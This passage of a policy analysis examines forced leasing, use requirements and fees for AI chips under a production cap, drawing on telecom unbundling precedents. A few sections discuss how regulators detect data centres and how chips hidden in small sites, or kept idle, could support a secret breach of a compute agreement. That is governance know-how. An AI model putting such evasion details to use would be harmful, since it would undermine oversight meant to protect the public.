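Congress came close to directing chip sales by law in 2025. The GAIN AI Act, led by Republican senator Jim Banks and co-sponsored by Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have required exporters of advanced chips to certify that American customers had received a right of first refusal. According to Mondaq, exporters would also have had to certify that they had no backlog of American orders and did not expect the export to create one. The first Senate text put American customers ahead of all foreign buyers, according to MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*. The version the Senate passed covered only sales to "countries of concern", according to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*.

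The Senate approved the chip provision in October as part of the annual defence bill, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The vote was on the whole bill, so it is weak evidence of support for the provision itself. The House version had no such provision, as Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) notes, and lawmakers left it out of the final bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called the omission a major win for Nvidia, which, like the White House, had opposed the provision.

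Brookings objected that a foreign buyer would hesitate to negotiate a deal that an American company could take over at the last minute. It also thought that public notice of pending sales would lower the value of American chips abroad, and that the bill's vague wording would make a company's compliance easy to second-guess. White House adviser David Sacks urged senators to drop the measure, and the administration feared it would interfere with its plan to flood world markets with American chips, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). CSIS similarly warned of losing customers to Chinese chipmakers in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*.

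The objection about market share would matter much less under an international cap, because Chinese factories could not simply expand to fill the gap. But the backlog test would become far stricter. American buyers would always be short of chips, so an exporter could hardly ever certify that it had no unfilled orders, and the priority rule would become an export ban.

Such a rule would also do little for newcomers. A right of first refusal is valuable to a company that can pay immediately, and the largest American cloud companies could use it to buy still more. A version meant to reduce entrenchment would have to give new entrants priority, as airport coordinators do with half the slot pool.

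By July 2026 the Senate had turned to other chip bills. *Tech* (2026), a news report reproduced by Senator Jim Banks's office, lists three that were due to go into the next defence bill. They would give Congress a say in chip exports to China, press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and make companies track chips abroad. Tracking would help a regulator find chips, but none of the three bills would make owners share them.

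### Property and crisis powers in Europe

European law gives governments more room. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows the state to take property in the public interest, under a law that provides fair compensation in good time. It separately allows laws to regulate how property is used where the general interest requires it. The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, makes a similar distinction between taking property and regulating its use.

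In *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a law that let long-term tenants buy their houses from a London estate. The court accepted that a forced transfer from one private party to another can serve the public interest, and that economic reform may justify paying less than full market value. A European government that took a $90,000 chip and paid, say, $50,000 would therefore have some chance of having that payment upheld.

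Forced leases have a closer precedent in housing. In *Hutten-Czapska v. Poland* (2006), the same court treated strict rent control, combined with limits on ending tenancies, as regulation of use. Poland still lost because the permitted rents did not cover building maintenance. A forced chip lease would have a much better chance of surviving a challenge if the payments covered electricity, upkeep and a reasonable return, even if the owner lost most of its scarcity rent.

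The European Chips Act of 2023 gives the European Commission emergency powers over chip manufacturing. If the EU declares a supply crisis, the Commission can require some manufacturers to prioritise orders for critical sectors, such as health care and energy, at a fair price. The duty falls on factories that have a special status under the Act or accepted the duty in return for public support. It does not cover chips already running in a data centre, and few of the world's leading AI chips come from European factories. Tying the duty to public support is still a useful model, because a government could ask for the same promise from any data centre that wanted a subsidy.

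### What a treaty could require of owners

A treaty binds governments, which must then impose duties on chip owners through their own law. It could oblige each country to run a leasing programme, use the same definition of an idle chip and keep a register of owners. It could also attach lease conditions to every production quota. Only a few countries make advanced chips, so this would be a practical way to cover new hardware worldwide.

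An international agreement could not remove constitutional protections. The US Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that such an agreement cannot free the government from the Constitution, so American owners would still be entitled to just compensation. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position in *Kadi* (2008), annulling a European measure that froze a man's assets to carry out a United Nations decision. China's constitution also provides for compensation when the state takes private property, but the Chinese government has more direct influence over the companies that own the chips.

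A uniform duty could therefore cost some countries much more than others. If two countries each leased out 100,000 chips for a year, and one had to pay owners $5 per chip-hour while the other had to pay $2, the first would pay about $4.4 billion and the second about $1.8 billion. The first country might ask for a shared fund or a smaller quota of leased chips.

If an American company keeps chips in Malaysia, both countries might count them towards their obligations, because Malaysia controls the building and the United States controls the company. The treaty would have to assign each chip to one country, most sensibly the country where it is installed, which can inspect it. The owner might then claim compensation under an investment treaty as well as under local law, so the governments would need to agree in advance which claim came first.

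## Prices, eligible lessees and whether incumbents lose ground

A government that can order leases must also set their price and decide who may apply. The price determines who gets the scarcity rent, and the eligibility rules determine whether the chips go to challengers or to other large companies, which is where EchoStar's spectrum went.

### Three ways to set the rental

Suppose the cap is tight enough that a chip rents for $6 an hour but costs $2 an hour to own and run. A regulator orders a large holder to lease out 10,000 of these chips for a year. The scarcity rent is $4 per chip-hour, or about $350 million for the year.

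| Rental | Lessee pays | Owner keeps above cost | Lessee saves against the market | State receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | $6 | $4 | $0 | $0 |
| Cost | $2 | $0 | $4 | $0 |
| Auction for the public purse | $6 | $0 | $0 | $4 |

A lessee that pays the market price gains only a guaranteed supply. This helps if every holder has refused to deal with it, but the year's lease would cost about $526 million, which few newcomers could raise.

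If access is priced at cost, the bill falls to $175 million, and many more companies apply than the regulator can serve, so it has to choose among them by queue, lottery or committee. If a lottery gives a chip to a project worth $3 an hour and turns away one worth $7, $4 an hour is wasted. Resale would correct this, because the winner could sublet the chip to the better project, but the winner would then make $4 an hour just from winning the lottery. Banning resale would prevent that gain but leave the chip with the worse project.

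An auction avoids the queue and the resale profit. The owner receives its $2 and the state takes the rest. Newcomers are no better off than in the open market unless the state spends some of that money on them, and a dominant holder might outbid them just to keep them from getting the chips. American owners would also argue that just compensation entitles them to the full $6, which would leave the state with nothing.

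One compromise is to give newcomers a 25 percent discount in the auction. A newcomer that can afford $4.50 can then bid $6 and match an established company. The state still collects $2.50, and the most a newcomer could make by illegally subletting the chip falls from $4 to $1.50 an hour.

### A formula that leaves the rent with the owner

Economists have long argued about what a company should charge a competitor for something they both need. Baumol and Sidak (1994), in *The Pricing of Inputs Sold to Competitors*, use the example of two railways that carry goods from A to C by way of B. Each owns track from B to C, but only one owns the track from A to B. Their "efficient component-pricing rule" sets what the other should pay to use it:

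access price = direct cost of access + profit the owner forgoes by providing it

The same formula works for chips. Suppose an AI developer sells a service for $9 per chip-hour. It spends $2 on the chip and $3 on everything else, leaving a $4 profit. If it leases the chip to a rival and loses the sale, it gives up that $4, so the formula sets the rental at $6, which covers the chip and the lost profit. At the same retail price, a rival that can do everything else for $2.50 makes 50 cents, while one that needs $3.50 would lose 50 cents and so doesn't enter the market.

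The rule is appealing because it admits only rivals that do the rest of the work more cheaply than the owner. But the owner makes $4 whether it serves the customer itself or leases out the chip, so it keeps all the scarcity rent.

Under the formula, the rental can also include monopoly profit. If the developer faces little enough competition to charge $12 for the service, it makes $7, and the rental rises to $9, well above the market price of a chip. Kahn and Taylor, in a comment published under the same title, broadly supported the rule but raised this problem. In a 1995 rejoinder, Baumol and Sidak agreed that regulators or competition must also hold down the price of the final product. They would limit that price to the level at which an efficient newcomer could enter.

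Under a chip cap, that limit would remove only part of the developer's gain. An efficient newcomer would pay $6 for a chip and $3 for everything else, so the limit would be $9. The developer would lose the $3 of monopoly profit and keep the $4 of scarcity rent.

*The Access Pricing Problem* explains that the forgone profit can be smaller if customers have alternatives. If only half of the rival's customers would otherwise have bought from the developer, leasing out an idle chip costs the developer only half as much in lost sales, but leasing out a busy chip still costs it everything the chip was earning. Sibley, Doane and Williams, in *Pricing Access to a Monopoly Input*, favour a version that ties the rental to the lessee's retail price. A lessee that undercut the owner would then pay less for access, so competition could gradually reduce the monopoly profit.

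The formula reached the courts in New Zealand, where Telecom owned the local telephone network and a new company, Clear, needed to connect to it. The Court of Appeal objected to the monopoly profit in Telecom's price. In 1994 the Privy Council overruled it, holding that the government could remove such profit through its separate powers to control prices. According to Baumol and Sidak, Telecom had accepted before the ruling that it should not collect monopoly profit from Clear, since the government could use those powers against it. A credible threat of price control may therefore lower a rental price without anyone having to calculate what that price should be.

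### American telephone networks, 1996 to 2006

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies in the United States to lease parts of their networks to competitors, a policy called unbundling, and regulators based the lease prices on cost. A competitor could lease just the line to a customer's home and connect it to its own switch, or lease both the line and the switching and sell telephone service with almost no equipment of its own.

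The FCC based the rental on the long-run cost of each part plus a reasonable share of common costs. It calculated that cost for the most efficient network a company could build around the existing exchanges, regardless of what the incumbent had spent. Incumbents objected, but the Supreme Court upheld the method in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* (2002).

Copying the FCC's method for chips would be a mistake. Suppose an old chip costs its owner $1.50 an hour, while a new one does four times as much work for $2. Under the FCC's method, the old chip should rent for 50 cents an hour, which is what the new chip costs for the same work. That makes sense if anyone can buy the new chip at cost, but under a cap the owner would have to match the cost of a replacement that hardly anyone could get. A cost-based chip rental should start from what the owner reasonably spent, less depreciation.

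The cheap telephone leases attracted many entrants. The FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2007) counts 81 entrants at the end of 1999 and 149 five years later. The count jumped to 326 by mid-2005, mainly because small companies had to start reporting.

| | December 1999 | June 2004 | June 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants' share of all lines | 4.3% | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| Lines leased with switching | 0.5 million | 17.1 million | 8.4 million |
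| Lines leased without switching | 1.0 million | 4.3 million | 4.4 million |
| Entrants' own lines | 2.7 million | 7.5 million | 10.7 million |

Most of the growth up to 2004 came from companies that leased everything. An appeals court then overturned parts of the rules, and in December 2004 the FCC (2004) ended incumbents' duty to lease switching for households and small businesses. Entrants could keep existing customers on the leased service for twelve months, for a dollar more than the old rate, but could not add new lines.

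Within two years of the June 2004 peak, the number of lines leased with switching halved. Mergers explain part of the fall. Two local companies, SBC and Verizon, bought AT&T and MCI respectively, long-distance companies that had been competing with them for local customers. The FCC then counted the acquired companies' lines in the buyers' territories as the incumbents' own. The entrants' total share held up better than the leases did, though the new reporting rule had added roughly two million lines to their count.

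Entrants' own lines did increase, but about four-fifths of the increase after mid-2004 came from lines over television cable, and cable companies already had wires into people's homes. The figures are therefore little evidence that companies used cheap leases to establish themselves and then built their own networks.

### British broadband, 2005 to 2009

The European Union kept its unbundling rules. In Britain, entrants could either resell BT's broadband service or install their own equipment in BT's local exchanges and lease only the copper lines. The second option cost about £100,000 per exchange but gave them control over speed and quality. Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2014) tracked the results in *Unbundling the incumbent*, using records from all 5,587 exchanges.

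| Supplier | Share of broadband customers, end of 2005 | End of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| BT's own retail business | 26% | 25% |
| Entrants reselling BT's service | 41% | 15% |
| Entrants with equipment in BT's exchanges | 2% | 38% |
| Cable | 31% | 22% |

By the end of 2009, entrants had equipment in 36 percent of exchanges. These were mostly large urban exchanges, so about 85 percent of telephone lines could get service from at least one such entrant. The average number of entrants in those exchanges had risen from 1.8 to 3.3.

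Unbundling also increased the number of people with broadband, but only in the early years, while the improvement in speed lasted longer. Average speeds were higher in exchanges that entrants had joined, entirely because the entrants' own connections were faster. The study has no data on prices, so it can't show whether customers were better off overall. It received funding through a research programme backed by Orange, an entrant in Britain and the incumbent in France.

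BT's retail share hardly changed. Entrants gained control of their equipment and took some customers from cable, but they mostly exchanged one form of dependence on BT for a better one. BT had separated its network business from its retail business in 2005 after repeated disputes about discrimination, and Nardotto and colleagues report no claims of discrimination after that.

### The dispute over investment

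Studies of investment are less favourable to unbundling. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, examined more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European countries over ten years. They estimate that access rules reduced total investment by about €16.4 billion. Incumbents and individual entrants invested less, although entrants as a group invested more because there were more of them.

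Deutsche Telekom, which had to share its own network, helped to pay for the research. The result also depends on a statistical correction for regulators' tendency to make access easier where incumbents had invested more. Without that correction, Grajek and Röller found no significant effect. The correction is reasonable, since ignoring this tendency would hide any harm, but it makes the €16.4 billion figure less certain than one from a direct comparison would be. The study does not measure whether consumers gained.

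*Unbundling the incumbent and deployment of high-speed internet* (Bourreau, Grzybowski and Hasbi, 2019) examined more than 36,000 French municipalities and found that those with more entrants on the copper network had less fast broadband in 2015. In theory, more competition could raise or lower investment. It lowers the profit from a new network, but it also lowers the profit from the old one, so a company has less to lose by replacing it. The first effect was apparently stronger in France. All the municipalities were under the same access rules, so the study doesn't measure what would have happened without unbundling.

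Supporters of unbundling hoped that entrants would climb a "ladder of investment", leasing at first and building later. *Did Mandatory Unbundling Achieve Its Purpose* (Hausman and Sidak) lists this among the four main reasons regulators gave for the policy. *Dynamic Entry and Investment in New Infrastructures* (Bacache-Beauvallet, Bourreau and Gaudin, 2014) tested the idea with data from 15 EU countries and found weak evidence that entrants moved from resale to leasing bare lines, and no evidence that they moved from leased lines to new networks.

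Lessees of AI chips could not readily move on to owning them, because they would have to buy from the same limited supply as everyone else. *A Critical Review of the "Ladder of Investment" Approach*, by Bourreau, Dogan and Manant, describes pushing lessees towards ownership with a rent that rises over time or a fixed date when access ends. Under a cap, either would mostly push lessees out of business, so the access duty would have to last about as long as the cap.

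Chips also differ from telephone lines in what the owner gives up. When a household left BT for an entrant, BT no longer needed that household's line. An AI developer that leases out a busy chip loses capacity it could have used for any of its customers, so it has more reason than BT did to resist.

### Who may lease

The regulator could start by barring from leasing any company that controls more than 1 percent of the world's AI compute, which is a little over 200,000 H100 equivalents on estimates for the end of 2025. This would exclude all five leading developers, but only if the rule counts chips that a company controls by contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none.

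The eligibility rule also has to account for investors. Ramzanali points out that the parent companies of the big cloud businesses can be a customer's supplier, competitor, buyer and investor at once. A startup part-owned by Google could lease chips from Amazon under a newcomers' scheme and use them to develop products for Google. But barring every company with a large investor would exclude most serious challengers. A better test is whether the investor can direct the chips' use or has exclusive rights to the results.

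The regulator has to decide what the scheme is for before it can set a limit per lessee. If the pool has 100,000 chips, a limit of 1,000 each would serve at least 100 organisations but give none of them enough to challenge the frontier companies. Without a limit, a single challenger could take the entire pool. The regulator could reserve 40,000 chips for small leases and offer the other 60,000 as three blocks of 20,000, with each block in one place. It would then have to choose three winners, and the rejected companies would probably accuse it of favouritism.

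A ban on resale would be hard to enforce. A lessee could run somebody else's model on the leased chips and sell the output, which is close to subletting, but many honest startups also serve customers by running open models, which anyone can download and use. The law could forbid lessees to reserve the chips' output for a barred company. It could also let them return unneeded chips for a refund, which would remove the best excuse for subletting.

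A chip regulator could also reserve cheap leases for training and research and leave ordinary commercial services to pay the market rate. The FCC limited use in a similar way in 2004, when it stopped entrants from leasing network parts to provide mobile or long-distance service because it considered those markets already competitive.

### How long a lease should last

If a training run takes three months, and preparation and testing take another three, the shortest practical lease is six months. A company that serves customers needs a longer lease, because no hospital or bank would rely on a service that might lose its chips within months. Lenders would also want a lease that outlasts the loan.

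A five-year lease would cover much of a chip's useful life and turn the lessee into another incumbent. One compromise is a two-year lease that the lessee can renew once if it still qualifies. A lessee that grew past the size limit could keep its chips for another year at the market rent. The FCC's 2004 transition similarly gave entrants time to move existing customers but barred them from adding new ones.

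The duty could end when there is enough competition instead of on a set date. The FCC kept most of the duty to lease high-capacity lines to business customers, but withdrew it in the largest exchange areas where at least four competitors had their own fibre connections. A chip law could release holders from the duty once, say, four independent companies offered large connected blocks, though under a binding cap that might never happen.

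### Protecting a lessee from its landlord

Encryption and wiping help protect the lessee's data and model, but they don't hide when the lessee is working, how many chips it uses, how much power they draw or how much data it moves. The landlord might be able to tell from these that a rival had started a large training run, and prepare a competing release. Ramzanali warns that large technology companies have an incentive to monitor their cloud customers' businesses.

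Even without looking at the lessee's work, the landlord can harm the lessee by giving it worse service. It could replace its own broken chips within an hour and the lessee's within a week, or give the lessee slower storage. Slow repairs matter because a few faulty chips can hold up a training run across thousands of linked chips. A lease should therefore set repair times, network speeds and compensation for delays, and let an auditor compare the lessee's service with the landlord's own.

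The British experience suggests that separating a company's divisions works better than handling complaints one by one. If one division runs the data centres and another develops AI models, with separate managers, bonuses and records, the first has less reason to mistreat a paying tenant. Full separation of ownership would be a stronger remedy, but it would break up companies that may gain from designing chips, buildings and models together.

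### Whether frontier incumbents would lose ground

An idleness rule would barely affect the leading developers if they used their chips heavily, as they probably would under a cap. Suppose a developer has a million chips that are busy 85 percent of the time. If the rule requires 80 percent use, the developer loses nothing. Even if it had to release every idle hour, it would keep the equivalent of 850,000 chips, while a rival would get the equivalent of 150,000, in scattered hours on changing machines.

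Mandated access could do more. A tenth of the compute that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025 would be about 610,000 H100 equivalents, roughly what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had. A 10 percent duty could therefore, in principle, supply one new competitor of about that size. Divided among ten lessees, it would give each about 61,000, less than a third of what Anthropic had at the end of 2024.

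A challenger training a frontier model would also need its chips in large connected clusters for months. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. A duty to lease out 10 percent of every data centre would give a challenger chips spread across many sites. If a run takes 100,000 chips 100 days, a lessee with 10,000 chips would need nearly three years, and its model would be badly out of date by then. Developers can split some training between sites, but this takes fast links and considerable skill.

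A regulator that wanted a frontier challenger should therefore require holders to lease out whole buildings. SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic shows that this can work when both sides want it. A holder leasing unwillingly would offer its oldest building, so the law would have to specify the age and type of chips as well as their number.

The lessee would still depend on its rival. Anthropic has grown while renting from two competitors, Google and SpaceX, which suggests that a lessee can survive such dependence. But Anthropic has several suppliers and signed its leases in a growing market. Dependence can also increase when a supplier sells the lessee's products. Anthropic sells access to its models through the big cloud companies, and Epoch AI cites reports that their share of this revenue came to $360 million in 2025, about 8 percent of Anthropic's total. A lessee in this position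 that complained about its supplier would risk losing a sales channel as well as its chips.

Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, are more optimistic about the large cloud companies. They argue that these companies have so far made it easier to enter AI by supplying computing, investment and customers, and that open models let newcomers avoid the cost of training from scratch. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, as did the French and Belgian telecoms regulators. The argument fits the 2025 market fairly well, but under a cap a cloud company could no longer serve a new customer by buying more chips. Meyers and Bourreau acknowledge that smaller developers may be growing more dependent on the large models, which access to chips alone would not change.

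If incumbents had to lease out 10 or 20 percent of their compute, they would probably stay ahead, because they would keep most of their chips, as well as their staff, data and customers. A requirement large enough to produce several equal competitors would take half or more of the incumbents' compute, which would be closer to breaking them up than to giving newcomers access.

### Smaller developers, universities and public bodies

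Organisations that don't need to match the leaders could gain much more from access. Ten thousand chips would be enough for 100 groups to have 100 each. With that many, a university could adapt an open model for medical research or repeat another laboratory's safety experiment. A small company could build a specialised translation service, and a public agency could run a model on confidential records without sending them to an AI developer.

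Renting 100 chips at cost instead of at the $6 market rate would save each group about $3.5 million a year. That is a large sum for a university department but a negligible one for a frontier developer. Access at cost would let a wider range of people study and use AI, but it would not make the market for the most capable models much more competitive.

A government could achieve most of this with grants. If it gave a university $3.5 million, the university could rent compute at the market rate from any supplier, and nobody would have to measure idle chips or supervise a holder forced to lease against its will. Grants would raise the market rate a little for everyone else. Compulsory leases make more sense where money can't buy what the lessee needs, such as when no holder will rent a large block of connected chips to a competitor.

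### Fees on holding chips

A government could instead charge for holding chips. The simplest version is a flat fee on every chip, whether busy or idle. In the example with a $6 rental and a $2 cost, a fee of $4 an hour takes the entire scarcity rent. The owner can't avoid the fee by running filler work. Buyers take on the fee, so chips also resell for less and a newcomer needs less money up front.

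The fee would have to follow the market. If the rent dropped to $5 and the fee stayed at $4, owners would have $1 left to cover a $2 cost. Some rents fell by more than that within weeks in late 2026, so a fee the legislature set once a year could easily be far too high.

A flat fee also does not discourage strategic withholding. The developer in the earlier example would earn $50,000 an hour by leasing 10,000 spare chips to a rival but lose $80,000 as a result. It would pay the fee whether or not it leased the chips, so it would still prefer to leave them idle.

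A surcharge that applies only to large users would change that calculation. Suppose a company pays an extra $4 an hour for every chip it controls above a threshold, but not for chips it leases to an independent smaller company. By leasing out the 10,000 chips, the developer would earn $50,000 an hour and save $40,000 in surcharges. The total is $10,000 more than it would lose to the rival, so it would prefer to lease.

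The surcharge also affects busy chips, which an idleness rule cannot. If a large developer's project earns $8 an hour from a chip, the developer will keep the chip when a newcomer offers $6. With the surcharge, the project is worth only $4 an hour to the developer, so it leases the chip to the newcomer. Society gives up $2 an hour of immediate value to get a stronger competitor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the competition is worth, but the surcharge at least makes the cost visible.

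Companies would try to split their chips among affiliates to stay below the threshold, so the regulator would need the same control test that it would use for leases. If it treated a cloud company's independent tenants separately, it would avoid penalising the firms that already serve newcomers.

A more radical option is a self-assessed tax, an idea associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. Each owner declares a price for its chips, pays a percentage of that price in tax each year, and must sell to anyone who offers the declared price. If a chip is worth $60,000 to its owner and the tax is 10 percent, declaring that value costs $6,000 a year. Declaring more would raise the owner's tax, and declaring less could force it to sell the chip for less than the chip is worth to it.

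This spares the regulator from valuing the chips or deciding whether they are idle. But a determined incumbent could still keep them from a rival by declaring a higher value. Declaring 10,000 chips at $100,000 each instead of $60,000 would cost an extra $40 million a year, while losing $80,000 an hour to the rival would cost about $700 million a year.

Forced sales could also break up a cluster if a buyer took 1,000 chips from the middle of it. To prevent this, owners would have to price the whole cluster together, at $600 million in this example, which only a rich company could pay. Worse, a startup that declared an honest price could lose its cluster to Google halfway through a training run, so even a self-assessed tax would need to bar the largest holders from buying.

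## Whether forced use would defeat the cap

A government that caps chip production presumably wants to slow AI development, so it should hesitate before making owners use their existing chips more. A use-it-or-lose-it rule increases the computing done by a fixed number of chips. Mandated access conflicts less with that goal because, when chips are already busy, it mostly moves computing from one company to another.

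### Five years of growth at once

The amount of computing done in a period is the number of chips each holder has, multiplied by the share of time it uses them, and added up over all holders:

computing done = (chips₁ × utilisation₁) + (chips₂ × utilisation₂) + …

A production cap limits only the number of chips. Suppose it lets the world's stock grow by 10 percent a year, and the average chip is busy half the time. If a rule raises utilisation to 80 percent, the same chips do 1.6 times as much computing. The rule would therefore add as much computing at once as about 4.9 years of permitted growth (ln 1.6 ÷ ln 1.1).

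The real increase would probably be smaller. A cap raises rents, which would bring many idle chips into use without any rule. Suppose three-quarters of the world's chips are already busy 80 percent of the time and the rest only 30 percent. Bringing the rest up to 80 percent would increase total computing by about 19 percent, or less than two years of growth. If some owners run filler instead of useful work, useful computing would rise by less.

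A government could offset even the full jump by cutting production quotas. The stock of chips would have to grow by about 5 percent a year instead of 10 for computing to reach the same level after ten years as it would have without the rule. But newcomers would then find even fewer new chips for sale.

Better algorithms weaken the cap faster than better utilisation does. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that pace, a 1.6-fold increase in computing is equivalent to about five months of algorithmic progress. Losing those months matters, but a cap that would fail if it lost them would not have lasted long anyway.

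### The same rule under a cap on use

If the law also limits how much computing everyone may do in total, forcing chips into use changes who computes but not how much. Suppose the limit is 12,000 chip-hours a day and one company uses all of it. If the government makes that company lease chips to a startup that runs them for 2,000 chip-hours, the company has to cut its own use to 10,000.

This works only if the cap applies to everyone's combined computing. Barnett describes a cap that would give each company or researcher a separate budget, for example 10²¹ operations a month. A company that had used up its budget could then lease its idle chips to a company that hadn't used its own, and total computing would rise. To prevent this, the law could require the owner to transfer part of its own budget with each lease.

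### Larger training runs and more experiments

Governments worried about the most capable models will care more about the largest training runs than about total compute. Whether leases make those runs larger depends on who gets the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so most of the chips released by a use rule could come from holders that don't train frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all their compute and would be keen to lease these chips too, if the eligibility rules let them.

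A lease between two frontier developers doesn't increase their combined compute. Epoch AI points out that Google DeepMind can't use the chips that Anthropic rents from Google.

Many released chips would be in small, scattered groups, which are bad for training. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. But a frontier developer could still use scattered chips to serve customers, which would free its own linked chips for training. If it has 100,000 linked chips and uses 40,000 of them to serve customers, leasing 40,000 scattered chips would let it train on all 100,000 instead of 60,000, so its largest run could be two-thirds bigger.

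Mandated access could have the opposite effect. If the same developer had to lease out 20,000 of its linked chips to small users, its largest training run would shrink. A regulator that wanted both more competition and smaller runs would prefer many small leases, although these would do little to create a frontier competitor.

Small leases can still speed up AI research. Barnett examined 36 improvements in training methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how much compute the original researchers had used and how powerful their hardware was. About half would have been possible on no more than eight H100s.

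In October 2026, renting eight H100s cost about $22 an hour on average, so most serious researchers didn't need a forced lease to get them. But the amount of hardware behind these improvements roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, which would cost nearly $2 million a month to rent at the 2026 price and more under a cap. Cheap leases of that size could let many more people work on better algorithms.

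Barnett's estimates cover only published experiments, not the failures that came before them, and he had no data on methods that the leading companies keep secret. The true compute requirements are therefore probably higher, which would make leases more important to researchers. But people with less hardware might have found ways to test the same ideas with less compute.

### More developers near the frontier

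A successful access rule creates more companies that could build a dangerous model. Suppose each capable company has a 2 percent chance per year of breaking the rules, independently of the others. With five companies, the chance that at least one breaks them is about 10 percent a year, and with fifteen it is about 26 percent. Enforcement also costs more when more actors could break the rules, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe.

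The independence assumption is too simple, because companies watch each other. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that this makes the danger worse, because a company or country that fears a rival is secretly racing ahead may want to go first. When more projects are capable, each has more rivals to fear.

Having fewer developers is not automatically safer, though. If three companies control all the frontier models, the public depends heavily on those three behaving well. In a reply to the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the people behind Plan A says one advantage of the plan is that it would give more companies in more countries access to frontier AI and let the public see how they train it.

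Leasing may be a reasonable compromise. A tenant can train a model, but the data centre's operator can cut the tenant's power within minutes if an inspector orders it. A newcomer with its own data centre in a friendly country would be much harder to stop. A government that wants more developers but worries about controlling them should therefore prefer leases to forced sales.

### Keeping the chips where inspectors can find them

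Leasing chips in place adds no new sites to inspect, but moving them can make them much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, partly because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

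If a regulator took 10,000 chips from one data centre and gave ten newcomers 1,000 each to install on their own premises, it would replace one conspicuous site with ten that are harder to spot. The regulator would know the addresses at first, but could lose track of chips that a newcomer later moved or sold. This is a strong reason to require remote leases instead, which also avoid the months needed to move the racks.

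Inspectors would still have more work inside the building, because ten tenants might run ten different kinds of software and each would want to keep its code secret from the others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that, with a serious effort, governments could be able to verify how data centres develop and run AI within a few years. One way would be to put purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and use a separate facility, trusted by all sides, to check the results without exposing private data. With leases in place, the same equipment could monitor one tenant after another.

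A use-it-or-lose-it rule would also help inspectors by making owners report what they have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* acknowledges that nobody has a complete breakdown of who owns the world's AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips to a company, but the facilities it had identified housed only 15 percent of the total. Even after further tracing, they expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

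Reports of idle chips would reveal stockpiles that a count of busy data centres could miss. But owners might hide idle chips to avoid losing them. A government could get much of the benefit, and give owners less reason to cheat, by requiring them to report every chip without making them use or give up idle ones.

### Idle chips in a sudden violation

A country or company that decides to break an agreement can use every chip it holds, including those that had been idle. The size of the stock therefore matters more than its average utilisation.

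In Plan A, the United States and China pause improvements in AI software but go on building chips. Forethought calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the deal collapsed, AI systems could use those chips to design better AI systems. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make this work about five times faster. On that basis, Forethought puts the speed-up at about 25 times in 2033 and 600 times in 2040. It calls the accumulated chips and unused software ideas "dry tinder".

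Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop the construction of chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through software. A production cap is a milder version of this. Forced use would not add to the stock of chips that could fuel rapid AI progress, but forced access could increase the number of projects able to trigger it.

A use rule could also affect how quickly and secretly an owner can violate the cap. Racks in a warehouse are little use in a sudden race, because connecting them takes months. Once a deadline forces the owner to switch them on, they are available for a forbidden project within hours. But if chips already have power and sit idle, the owner can use them for a secret run without taking capacity from customers. If independent tenants were using those chips, the owner would have to evict them, and they would probably complain.

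Plan A keeps some chips idle on purpose. The United States and China would each locate their data centres where the other could destroy them in response to a violation. Each would also keep some chips in cold storage, safe from such an attack. A use-it-or-lose-it rule with no exception for stored chips would take away the chips a country was saving for use after an attack.

### Wear and wasted electricity

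If heavier use makes chips fail sooner, the extra failures will offset some of the extra computing. Suppose factories add new chips equal to 15 percent of the stock each year. If 5 percent of chips fail annually at 50 percent utilisation, the stock grows by 10 percent a year. If 8 percent fail at 80 percent utilisation, it grows by only 7 percent. After ten years, the heavily used stock would do about 1.2 times as much computing as the lightly used one, down from 1.6 times at the start.

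Wear would not help slow AI if the government automatically let holders replace failed chips, and would only make forced use more expensive. Failures from filler work would be worse, since they would waste scarce chips.

Filler also uses electricity. Suppose owners of a fifth of the world's 20 million or so chips ran filler for an extra 30 percent of the time. At about a kilowatt per chip and $80 per megawatt-hour, this would use an average of 1.2 gigawatts and cost about $850 million a year. The filler would not advance AI, so it would not defeat the cap directly, but it would make the cap harder to enforce. Low power consumption is useful evidence that a data centre isn't training anything, and a rule that encouraged everyone to keep their chips busy would destroy that evidence.

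### Forced use under the MIRI agreement

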